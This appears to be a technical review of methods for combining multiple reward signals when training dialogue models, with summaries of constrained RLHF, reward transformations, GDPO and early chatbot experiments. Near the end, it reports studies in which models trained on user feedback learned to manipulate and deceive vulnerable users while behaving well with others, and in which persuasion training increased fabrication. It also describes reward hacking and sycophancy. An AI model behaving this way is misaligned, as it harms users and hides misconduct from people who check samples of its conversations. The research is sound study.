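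An average can also hide failures. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives two replies, one with a cost of −10 and one with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one reply is unsafe. In one of the paper's experiments, the starting model already met the limit on average while nearly half its replies were unsafe, and training with the average constraint did not make it safer. The paper's method counts every negative cost as zero before averaging. This raises the average in the example to 2.5, because the very safe reply no longer offsets the unsafe one. In the experiment, this change reduced the number of unsafe replies.

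Yes-or-no costs avoid the problem of negative values, but a 5% limit on failures still doesn't control where they occur. All of them could fall in long conversations. A developer could set a separate limit for each kind of conversation.

The method also does not guarantee that the finished model will meet its limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. That paper proposes a version that should meet the limit with high probability. Any such assurance depends on the cost model, which may misjudge replies.

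Constraints suit specificity better than gates because the developer can set a target below 100%. Requiring about 75% of replies to be specific would match the rate for humans in the Meena study and allow simple acknowledgements. Constraints also suit sensibleness when a few failures are tolerable and the classifier is too unreliable to gate each reply.

### Diminishing returns

In a weighted sum, a point of preference is worth as much to an excellent reply as to a poor one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, changed this by transforming each score before adding it:

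transformed score = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The reference score, r_ref, is the score of a reply to the same message that the developer considers good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the new reply to that reference. The transformed score is the logarithm of this probability, so it can approach zero but never exceed it.

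When a reply's score rises from 3 points below the reference to the same level as the reference, its transformed score rises by 2.36. The next 3 points add 0.64, and the 3 after that add only 0.05, so policies gain most by improving their weakest replies.

This also limits the reward for tiny differences that may come from errors in the reward model. Suppose two replies would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the slightly better reply by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01.

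Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the transformed scores favours replies that are good in every respect. Suppose one reply has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two attributes, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same total, 4.39. After the transformation, the comparison is between 0.9 × 0.9, which is 0.81, and 0.45 × 0.99, which is about 0.45, so the balanced reply is favoured by a factor of about 1.8. This calculation assumes that, for a given reply, the judgement on one attribute doesn't affect the judgement on the other. Halo effects among raters would violate this assumption.

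Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method by training a small Google model to be helpful and harmless. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed scores produced more replies that beat the starting model's median on both attributes, and the rewards for the two attributes were more evenly balanced. A larger reward model judged the replies, but it was trained on the same preference data, so its scores may contain some of the same errors as the training scores.

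In tests on one attribute at a time, the transformation reduced list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which raised reward scores. Neither subtracting the reference alone nor taking the logarithm alone improved training for helpfulness.

The reference score is used in place of a weight. Lowering an attribute's reference score makes its returns diminish sooner, so training concentrates on the other attributes. For helpfulness alone, the researchers set the reference above the scores of 85% of the starting model's replies. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal.

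This method suits preference well, because it still rewards likeable replies but gives little extra for extreme scores. It also suits specificity, where the developer may want enough detail and no more. For sensibleness, a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels already gives a probability, so the developer can take its logarithm without choosing a reference. A probability of 0.99 lowers a reply's score by 0.01 points, 0.5 lowers it by 0.69 and 0.01 lowers it by 4.6. The penalty becomes large for replies that are unlikely to be sensible, but it grows gradually instead of jumping at a threshold.

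### Normalising before or after adding

Many developers now use a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several replies to each message, subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes a reply more probable if this value is positive and less probable if it is negative.

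When training uses several rewards, developers usually add them before normalising. Liu and colleagues found that this can discard information. Suppose a group has two replies, X and Y, and each can earn one point for making sense and one for pleasing the user. If X earns nothing and Y earns one point, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so Y's training signal is 0.5 / 0.71, or 0.71. If Y earns both points, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the second point leaves Y's signal unchanged at 0.71.

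Their method, *GDPO*, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Y then receives 0.71 for each point it earns that X does not. The table shows Y's signal under both methods, and X receives the same number with the opposite sign.

| X earns | Y earns | Y's signal, adding first | Y's signal, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sensibleness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
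| Nothing | Sensibleness and preference | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Sensibleness | Sensibleness and preference | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sensibleness | Preference | 0 | 0 |

A final step rescales the signals across the whole batch of messages, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. After rescaling, a signal of 1.41 is still about twice as large as one of 0.71.

The last row shows that the method is limited, because the signals cancel when one reply has only sensibleness and the other only preference. With equal weights, they also cancel when two of three replies earn only one reward and the third earns only the other, although Liu and colleagues suggest this as a case where *GDPO* can distinguish replies with equal totals. The developer still has to decide which attribute matters more, by setting unequal weights or a gate.

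In a test of calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with *GDPO* averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five training runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Simply omitting the division by the standard deviation left the model with no correctly formatted answers in this test. In mathematics, *GDPO* usually improved both accuracy and length, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on some tests. With three rewards for writing code, the two methods passed about as many tests, but *GDPO* produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

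Other researchers have since used it to improve prompts to image generators (*APE*, 2026) and to train a search agent (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026).

The evidence is weaker for conversation. When Liang and colleagues compared the methods on helpfulness and safety, *GDPO* did no better than adding the scores first. It averaged 3.20 against 3.26 on one test set, and the results were almost identical on the other two. Their rewards were continuous scores from learned models, which seldom tie exactly as 0-or-1 rewards do. However, their formula applies the final rescaling within each group rather than across the batch. In the two-reply example, this would turn 1.41 back into 0.71, so the comparison may not have tested the method fairly.

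Normalising each reward separately works well for a yes-or-no sensibleness score. If one of eight replies is nonsensical, it receives a signal of −2.47 and the others receive 0.35 each. If all eight make sense, the sensibleness score has no effect and the signal depends on the preference score. Continuous scores, such as probabilities, are riskier because normalisation can magnify trivial differences, as it can with Sparrow's rule scores. A developer can avoid this by rounding the probabilities to yes or no before normalising.

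### Leaving the weights open

All these methods fix the trade-off between scores during training. But users may want different trade-offs, and a developer may want to change it later without retraining.

One way to combine the scores is to train a separate model for each attribute and then merge the models. They must all start from the same original model so that each parameter in one corresponds to a parameter in the others. Each parameter in the merged model is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters. For example, if a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, equal weights make it 0.4 in the merged model.

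Jang and colleagues used this method to let people choose between simple and expert answers, brief and detailed ones, and friendly and unfriendly ones. Six models covered the eight combinations. With ten such pairs, 20 models would cover 1,024 combinations. They also compared merging with a single model trained on all eight combinations and given the user's wishes in its prompt. When GPT-4 was the judge, the merged models had an average win rate of 55.2% against several alternatives, and the single model had 52.5%. Human judges favoured the single model, by 58.7% to 55.3%.

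Merging models trained on separate rewards can work poorly when each model neglects the other attributes. Gupta and colleagues merged models trained separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model scored highest on its own attribute but did badly on the other, so the merged models balanced the two attributes less well than a single model trained on both. In *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a merged 8-billion-parameter model averaged 6.2 for helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a language model, while a model trained on just one of the two rewards averaged 7.1.

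These results suggest that merging is a poor way to add sensibleness to a preference-trained model. Neither model is rewarded for combining the two qualities, so one trained only for preference may learn to write appealing nonsense, and one trained only for sensibleness may learn to say "I don't know".

The main alternative is to train one model to follow weights written in its prompt. Gupta and colleagues placed a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3" before each message and varied the numbers at random during training. The model wrote two replies, and reward models scored them on both attributes. Training then made the reply with the higher weighted total more probable.

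Which reply scores highest can depend on the weights, so the model learns to adjust its replies to them. Ultes and colleagues' 2017 policy worked on the same principle.

Gupta and colleagues tested 11 weightings and found that their single model usually offered better compromises than the alternatives. The scores came from the same reward models used in training, so part of the gain could be over-optimisation. A separate language model used as a judge also preferred the single model's replies.

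He, Yang and colleagues trained the model to make its average scores match the requested proportions. They measured how much of the range of possible scores a set of policies covers, with larger numbers indicating better and more varied compromises. For humour and helpfulness, their model scored 14.2, compared with 6.8 for models trained on fixed weights. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2 and 9.0. They tried 11 weightings for their own model but only five for the fixed-weight models, which favours their method on this measure.

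Liang and colleagues combine policies during text generation. For each reward, they train a separate set of instructions, stored as numbers, to create a different version of the same underlying model. At each step, the system adds up the versions' scores for every possible next token, using weights that the user can change. It also subtracts the scores of a version trained to fail on at least one reward. On helpfulness and safety, this method averaged 3.41 on the test set, compared with 3.26 for adding the rewards.

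Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to keeping the rewards apart, which prevents conflicts between them within the same update. In theory, though, combining perfectly trained policies in this way gives the same result as training one policy on the weighted sum, apart from the effect of the version trained to fail. The advantage must therefore come from that version or from easier training. The method also needs more computation for each token, because every version processes it.

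Leaving weights open suits attributes about which users reasonably differ, such as warmth, humour and length. Specificity may be one of them, since some people like a detailed response to every remark and others find it tiring. Few users would ask for less sensibleness, and training with a low weight on it gives the model practice in writing nonsense. A developer could instead keep a gate on sensibleness throughout training and vary only the weights on the other scores.

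## Experiments that train a dialogue model on user signals

Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups trained or steered chatbots using signs that people were enjoying the conversation, such as laughter, cheerful replies and a willingness to keep chatting. Their models were small and often made little sense even before this training, so the ratings below are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would score. The studies are still useful because the researchers published their exact rewards and, in most cases, had people talk to the resulting models.

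### Rewards for laughter, sentiment and long conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, began with recurrent neural networks (an older design than today's language models) trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. They put more than 40 versions online and collected 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and the chatbot's reply. A program then computed rewards from the text, so nobody had to label it. The main reward was a weighted sum of seven terms.

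| Term | What earned it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A question word and a question mark in the chatbot's reply | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Each "ha" in the user's response | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | A long response from the user | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | Positive emotion in the user's response | 0.142 |
| Change in sentiment | The user's happiest moment coming after the unhappiest | 0.142 |
| Similarity | A reply close in meaning to the user's message | 0.138 |
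| Conversation length | More turns in the conversation | 0.120 |

The models learned from this fixed log without any new conversations. Afterwards, 90 paid workers chatted with them for at least three turns each and gave 718 sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

Without a KL penalty, the model asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. Its language was implausible, with questions such as "where did you say to me?". The table compares it with three models trained with a KL penalty and with the model that training started from. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

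| Model | Quality | Fluency | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.11 ± 0.41 | 4.34 ± 0.44 | 3.02 ± 0.47 |
| Seven rewards, no KL penalty | 1.87 ± 0.30 | 2.36 ± 0.42 | 1.91 ± 0.32 |
| Seven rewards, KL penalty, version 1 | 2.33 ± 0.41 | 3.73 ± 0.53 | 2.31 ± 0.44 |
| Seven rewards, KL penalty, version 2 | 2.38 ± 0.39 | 3.24 ± 0.47 | 2.38 ± 0.45 |
| Seven rewards, KL penalty, version 3 | 2.60 ± 0.43 | 3.47 ± 0.42 | 2.49 ± 0.44 |

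The model that failed was already training on a combination of seven rewards, but none of them measured whether its replies made sense. The similarity term came closest, since the researchers included it to keep the chatbot on topic, but a garbled reply can still use words close in meaning to the user's. The question term was the easiest to exploit, because the chatbot could earn it regardless of what the user did.

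None of the trained models beat the starting model on quality. The KL-controlled models drew more positive reactions from users than the starting model, but people rated two of the three clearly lower, and the third's lower rating could be due to chance. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not fully cover what makes a good conversation.

The missing sense term was probably not the only cause of the collapse. The researchers used Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring and the model picks the word with the highest estimate. Suppose ten words are all truly worth 1, but each estimate is wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. The highest of the ten will average about 1.4, so the model picks a word largely because its estimate is too high. This model learned from a fixed log, so it could not test its choices and correct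 such errors as it could have with live users. It also chose among 20,000 words at every step, which left much more room for overestimates than the ten in the example. The reward both omitted an attribute and rested on bad estimates, and the experiment does not separate the two faults.

### The KL penalty as an unlabelled coherence score

The penalty addresses both faults. It has two parts, one favouring language the starting model finds likely and the other favouring variety.

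The first part protects coherence. Ziegler and colleagues, who adopted the penalty from this line of work, found that their model wrote gibberish without it, even when they kept a bonus for variety. Suppose the starting model gives a normal question a probability of one in a thousand and a garbled one a probability of one in a million. For the trained policy to write both equally often, the garbled question's reward must be about 6.9 × β higher, because 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. The penalty therefore works like a coherence score that needs no labels, provided that incoherent replies are the ones to which the starting model gives low probability.

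That condition held only partly. When a user thanked one KL-controlled model for a kind remark, it answered, "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think." Each phrase is ordinary English, but the apology makes no sense as a reply to thanks. Staying close to the starting model preserves its incoherence as well as its vagueness, which was a serious limitation for a model that started at 3 out of 7.

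### One signal at a time

Jaques and colleagues also trained eight models, each on a single reward and all with the KL penalty. The model rewarded for users' positive sentiment had the highest quality rating, at 2.47. The one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 2.14, and the one trained on similarity scored lowest, at 1.93.

The margins of error on these ratings are between 0.3 and 0.4, so the margin on a difference between two models is about 0.5. Sentiment's lead of 0.33 over votes could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 0.54 over similarity just exceeds that margin, but among eight models one such gap may well appear by chance.

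The similarity term, which rewarded closeness in meaning, was the closest to a coherence reward. However, people rated the model trained on it 2.11 for relatedness, below the 2.42 they gave the sentiment model.

Laughter was extremely rare in the conversations. The model trained to elicit it became the most supportive and cheerful of the eight, but received the worst balance of upvotes and downvotes. Votes were also scarce, even though the researchers had asked people to cast them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives two reasons why such data can mislead a reward model. The data contain no definite negatives, since a user who does not react may still have liked the reply, and the replies that draw reactions are not a representative sample.

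### The 2020 follow-up

Jaques, Shen and colleagues then chose their rewards more carefully in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). Their log had grown to 45,179 exchanges after filtering. They computed 30 candidate scores and kept eight that were higher for replies with upvotes than for replies with downvotes. Conversation length and specificity did not meet this criterion. The new combination gave 30% of its weight to avoiding repetition and 30% to similarity. The rest went to users' sentiment and laughter and to the chatbot's own sentiment and questions.

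Eighty workers talked to the models for at least six turns each. The table shows votes and reactions in standard deviations from the average. "Reactions" combines signals such as users' sentiment and laughter.

| Model | Quality | Diversity | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.65 ± 0.46 | 4.05 ± 0.52 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Eight rewards, no KL penalty | 1.30 ± 0.19 | 1.15 ± 0.13 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
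| Eight rewards, KL penalty, version 1 | 1.98 ± 0.44 | 2.30 ± 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Eight rewards, KL penalty, version 2 | 2.23 ± 0.44 | 2.65 ± 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Training with the penalty improved users' reactions, but their votes and ratings went down, even though the researchers had used votes to choose the rewards. A developer who measured only laughter and sentiment would have replaced the starting model with a worse one.

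The largest loss was in diversity. All the trained models repeated themselves more than the starting model did, even though two terms in the reward discouraged repetition. Jaques and colleagues suspect that training settled on a narrow range of conversations that had gone well because the log was too small. Including an attribute in the reward evidently does not guarantee that training will improve it.

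Combining rewards did not help here. The researchers used the same algorithm as version 1 to train eight more models on one reward each. Seven used rewards from the combination, with the two repetition terms treated as one, and the eighth used people's upvotes and downvotes. On the sum of the five ratings that people gave each model, version 1 scored 11.3 and the single-reward models scored between 12.1 and 15.5, with the model rewarded for avoiding repetition scoring highest. The starting model scored 16.0, but with margins of error of about 2 points, it may not be better than the best single-reward model.

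### Practice against a copy

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot talk to a frozen copy of itself instead of training it on a fixed log. They rewarded it for positive sentiment, questions, similarity, low repetition and low toxicity. These are properties of the chatbot's text rather than reactions from users, but people rated the results.

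"Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog" compares two training methods, REINFORCE and VHRL. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each word. VHRL also adjusts a list of numbers that the model produces before writing a reply and that shapes the reply as a whole. Training to reduce toxicity cut the share of replies containing a swear word from 1.5% to less than 0.5%.

When the researchers combined all five rewards, the sum of four ratings fell from 14.27 for the starting model to 13.84 with REINFORCE, but rose to 14.49 with VHRL. REINFORCE's drop was mostly in diversity. The rating for overall quality changed little, from 2.84 for the starting model to 2.89 with REINFORCE and 2.91 with VHRL. These differences are small and the study reports no margins of error, so the safest reading is that the chatbots became less toxic with little or no loss in ratings.

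The training formula had no KL penalty, but nothing like the 2019 collapse occurred. This supports the view that learning from a fixed log caused much of that collapse, although the rewards also differed and half the weight here was on avoiding repetition.

The REINFORCE model rewarded only for asking questions failed by learning to repeat a single question. Of the ten models trained on one reward, it had the lowest ratings but the longest conversations, so Saleh and colleagues would have picked the worst model if they had chosen by conversation length. VHRL, trained on the same reward, had the highest ratings of the ten.

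### Forcing replies to be specific

Making replies more specific can also make them less sensible, even without reinforcement learning. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues treated rare words as a sign of specificity. As their chatbot wrote, they added each word's rarity, multiplied by a weight, to its log-probability. More than 100 people rated each setting on scales from 1 to 4 after six turns of conversation.

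| Weight on rare words | Interesting | Engaging | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.35 | 2.41 | 3.28 |
| 0 | 2.84 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 2.93 | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 2.49 | 2.39 | 2.87 |

A moderate weight made the chatbot slightly more engaging, but a heavy one made its replies incoherent. In one example, a user says they are studying law. At a weight of 3, the chatbot asks how long they have been studying. At 7, it claims to have "majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10, it produces a string of rare words from several languages.

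The researchers also showed people pairs of conversations and asked only which chatbot was more interesting. The version with a weight of 4 beat the unweighted one 75.5% of the time, and the version with a weight of 6 beat it 84.1% of the time. A weight of 6 looks better when judged by interest alone, but this comparison did not measure the accompanying loss of sense.

Increasing the weight on similarity to the user's message also lowered the makes-sense rating, from 3.70 with no weight to 3.41 at a weight of 5 and 2.63 at 13, where replies became lists of related words. This and the poor result for similarity in 2019 suggest that closeness in meaning is a bad substitute for a coherence score.

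See and colleagues also tried a gentler method, which lowered the makes-sense rating less. They labelled their training conversations by how rare the words were, trained the chatbot with those labels, and then used the labels to make it choose rarer words. When its words were about as rare as those produced with a weight of 4, its makes-sense rating was 3.55. This method kept replies close to human examples, much as a KL penalty keeps them close to the starting model, but it allowed a narrower range of specificity.

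### Signals from a deployed chatbot

By 2023, researchers had far more data from real users. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. For each user signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would receive it, then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and kept the one the classifier scored highest.

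People compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's usual one and picked the more "sensible, engaging, and friendly" of the two. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. A language model judged the other properties.

| Signal | Lead (points) | Off-topic (%) | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual replies) | – | 11.5 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
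| User replies at all | −1.0 | 16.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| User writes a joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Choosing replies that kept people talking did not improve preference and seemed to make the chatbot more provocative. Choosing replies that drew joy halved the number of controversial replies. With 200 replies per signal, this decrease is statistically clearer than the increase seen when choosing replies that kept people talking. That increase could only just be explained by chance. Pang and colleagues add that less controversy is not always good, since it may prevent serious discussion of injustice or misfortune.

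Long user responses, the signal with the largest lead, also came with more unfriendly and off-topic replies, though these increases could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded new replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the lead grew from 12.0 to 15.9 points for long responses and from 9.5 to 16.8 for joy. Removing bad replies should increase the lead somewhat, but the results suggest that a filter for these faults would complement a user signal.

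These results are milder than those of 2019, partly because choosing the best of n replies shifts the output much less than reinforcement learning can. Every candidate is a reply BlenderBot might have written anyway, and the KL divergence from BlenderBot's original distribution is at most log n − (n − 1) / n, which is about 2.0 for n = 20.

### What stronger models change

Current models are already fluent before they are trained on user signals, so this training is much less likely to produce broken sentences, but the signals are still noisy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the feedback that users give in their next message. Using the feedback's content, as well as whether it was positive, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

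Researchers now often replace users with simulations or automated scores, which makes the reward an even less direct measure of real enjoyment. In *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of humour in conversation, training raised an automated "retention" score from 0.65 to 0.74 over 1,000 matched sessions. Neither this score nor the study's humour score comes from people, so the gain is not evidence that anyone would laugh more or stay longer.

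Stronger models can also exploit a user signal while remaining coherent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

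A sensibleness score would have caught the garbled questions of 2019, but a manipulative reply can easily score well on it. The attribute missing from the reward is now more likely to be honesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. A reward that also covered how the model persuaded, combined with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model, could improve both its conduct and its persuasiveness.

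## Experiments that compare one reward with several

Experiments on separate rewards test three claims. The first is that training on several scores produces a better model than training on a single preference score. The second is that constraints combine scores better than a weighted sum does. The third and most ambitious is that a good method can reduce the trade-off between attributes, so that improving one worsens another by less. Most studies test only one or two of these claims.

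### Holding each score at its proxy point

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, compared constraints with weighted sums of rewards on a small dialogue task. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. The model was given part of a conversation and generated the next turn, and two rewards compared its reply with what the person had said. One, METEOR, measured overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other gave a point if a classifier found that both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

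The researchers measured true quality as the average of six other automatic scores, three for overlap with the human reply and three for variety. They chose this average to reveal over-optimisation of both rewards, and did not intend it to represent human judgement.

When a model was trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell. The reward's value when quality peaked is called its *proxy point*.

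A score's proxy point can shift if another score rises too. Suppose quality is highest when two scores both equal 5, and falls by the square of each score's distance from 5. If training raises the first score and leaves the second unchanged, quality peaks when the first reaches 5. Now suppose the scores are correlated, so that both rise from zero and the second gains half a point for every point the first gains. Quality then peaks when the first score is 6, because the second is only 3 and raising it still improves quality. If the first score likewise rises half as fast as the second in a run that trains on the second, a developer who measures the two proxy points separately will set both targets at 6, although quality is highest when both scores are 5.

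Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the quality they had measured at many combinations of the two scores. They used its highest point, an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, as their targets.

Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each score at its target. Each score's weight is a Lagrange multiplier, but here it can become negative, so training can lower a score that has passed its target.

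This method produced higher quality than a weighted sum, even though the researchers chose the sum's weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. A looser version, which only required each score to reach its target, did almost as well. Moving the targets up or down by 10% reduced quality, and so did using proxy points measured one at a time.

The constrained methods had an advantage because their targets came from the same quality measure used to judge the results. But another baseline, which used fixed weights to penalise each score's squared distance from the same targets, did worse, so adjusting the weights during training probably helped in its own right. One constrained method, which maximised both rewards up to their targets, did worse than the other two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

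They also tested a method that searches for the targets during a single run. When they added BLEU as a third reward, this method beat the weighted sum using one-third of the total training steps, but BLEU was also one of the six scores in the quality measure.

The study had no model trained on a single preference score and no human judges. To find proxy points for real conversations, a developer would need people to rate replies at many combinations of scores.

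### Several scores against one preference score

A fair test of whether several scores beat one would train the same model both ways, on labels that cost about the same. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) came close. It trained T5-large, an older language model, to write paragraph-length answers to questions using passages it was given. Workers labelled answers to about 2,800 questions in two ways. In one task, they marked three kinds of error in an answer: irrelevance, repetition or incoherence; false or unsupported claims; and missing information. In the other, they compared four answers and said which they preferred. Each task took about six minutes per question.

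Training on the preference score reduced factual errors but made the answers less relevant, more repetitive and less coherent than before. Training on three separate scores reduced factual errors further and avoided this decline, but it barely improved relevance and coherence over the starting model.

People then compared 200 pairs of answers for overall quality. They preferred the model trained on separate scores in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. A lead this small could easily be due to chance. The lead on completeness, 19.5% to 9.5%, is less likely to be. The preference-trained model should also have had an advantage in the overall comparison, because its reward model had learned from this kind of judgement.

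Two other differences could explain some of these gains. One is timing. The preference reward came once, at the end of an answer, whereas the rewards for relevance and facts came after each clause or sentence. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues tested both timings with the same toxicity scorer. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.130 when the reward came at the end and 0.081 when it came after every sentence, so timing alone can make a large difference.

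The preference reward model was also weak. It predicted 57.2% of people's choices correctly, when guessing would get about half. The completeness model got 70.9% of its comparisons right. A better preference model might have closed the gap, although one reason for using separate scores is that long answers are hard to judge as a whole.

Using separate rewards did not remove the trade-offs between them. When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, average answer length rose from 75 to 110. The share of sentences that their reward models classified as free of factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of clauses classified as relevant and coherent fell from 64% to 43%. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages it was given.

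Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, ran a similar experiment on conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of replies on twelve principles, including factuality, relevance, repetitiveness and sycophancy, and Williams trained a separate reward model for each principle. The baseline was one reward model trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons under more general principles.

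Crowdworkers talked to two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and chose between their replies at each turn. They preferred the version trained on separate scores by a large margin. GPT-4 Turbo, judging models of several sizes, also favoured the versions trained on separate scores, but the advantage shrank as model size increased.

Williams tried seven ways to combine the scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and the geometric mean. All seven clearly beat the single reward model, and the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. The comparison used GPT-2-medium, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The results suggest that the gain came from the separate labels and scorers and that the combining rule mattered little. The rules rank replies differently only when some replies are good in one respect and bad in another, so the choice of rule might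 matter more after stronger optimisation, or for a model that has learned to write appealing but incoherent replies.

Williams also used the weights to examine what people had rewarded. In a weighted sum fitted to the human choices in HH-RLHF, only the score for avoiding sycophancy had a negative weight, which means the chosen replies tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Setting that weight to zero or making it positive slightly reduced accuracy in predicting the human choices, as expected if those choices favoured sycophancy.

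In another test, Llama 2 trained with reward models built on GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth as many parameters, did as well as Llama 2 trained with a single Llama-sized reward model. The smaller reward models may also have been at a disadvantage because they came from a different model family than Llama 2. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that such a mismatch can significantly harm training, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score. Experiments that compare one reward with several should therefore build all the reward models on the same base.

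Attribute labels can also help a developer who trains the policy on a single score. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a reward model trained jointly on preference comparisons and attribute ratings. The ratings made its preference score harder to exploit on replies unlike its training data. The comparisons improved its attribute scores enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Some of the benefit of separate labels may therefore come from training the reward model on them, whether or not the policy receives separate rewards.

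### Floors under the other scores

More recent work has returned to constraints, with larger models. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) maximise one attribute while keeping the others above a set minimum. Their method, MOPO, trains directly on comparisons. For each attribute, it estimates how often the policy's replies would be preferred to a set of reference replies.

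Developers seldom know in advance which floors a model can meet, so MOPO sets them during training. At regular intervals, it estimates the current policy's win rate on each secondary attribute and sets the next floor at a fixed fraction of that rate. If the policy wins 60% of comparisons on harmlessness and the fraction is 0.9, the next floor is 54%. The researchers use deliberately low estimates because estimates from limited data are sometimes too high.

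A moving floor is weaker than a fixed one. If the policy dropped to its floor every time, the floors in this example would fall from 54% to 48.6% and then to 43.7%. A developer who wants 95% of replies to make sense would need a fixed floor.

In a toy problem where the best compromises (the Pareto front) were known, policies trained on weighted sums missed much of the front, while a constrained search came close to it. The researchers then trained language models ranging from phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The table shows results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored by three public reward models. The weighted sum is the method of Zhou and colleagues, and PARM takes the user's weights as an input.

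| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| Weighted sum | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Each model in the first three rows did badly on both attributes missing from its reward, which shows how much an incomplete reward can hurt performance. These rows don't show that several scores work better than a general preference score, because none of the models was trained on one.

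MOPO beat the weighted sum on all three attributes, which supports using constraints. PARM, which sets no minimum scores, did better than MOPO on harmlessness but worse on the other two attributes. The trade-off is still large, as MOPO reached only about half the helpfulness score of the model trained on helpfulness alone.

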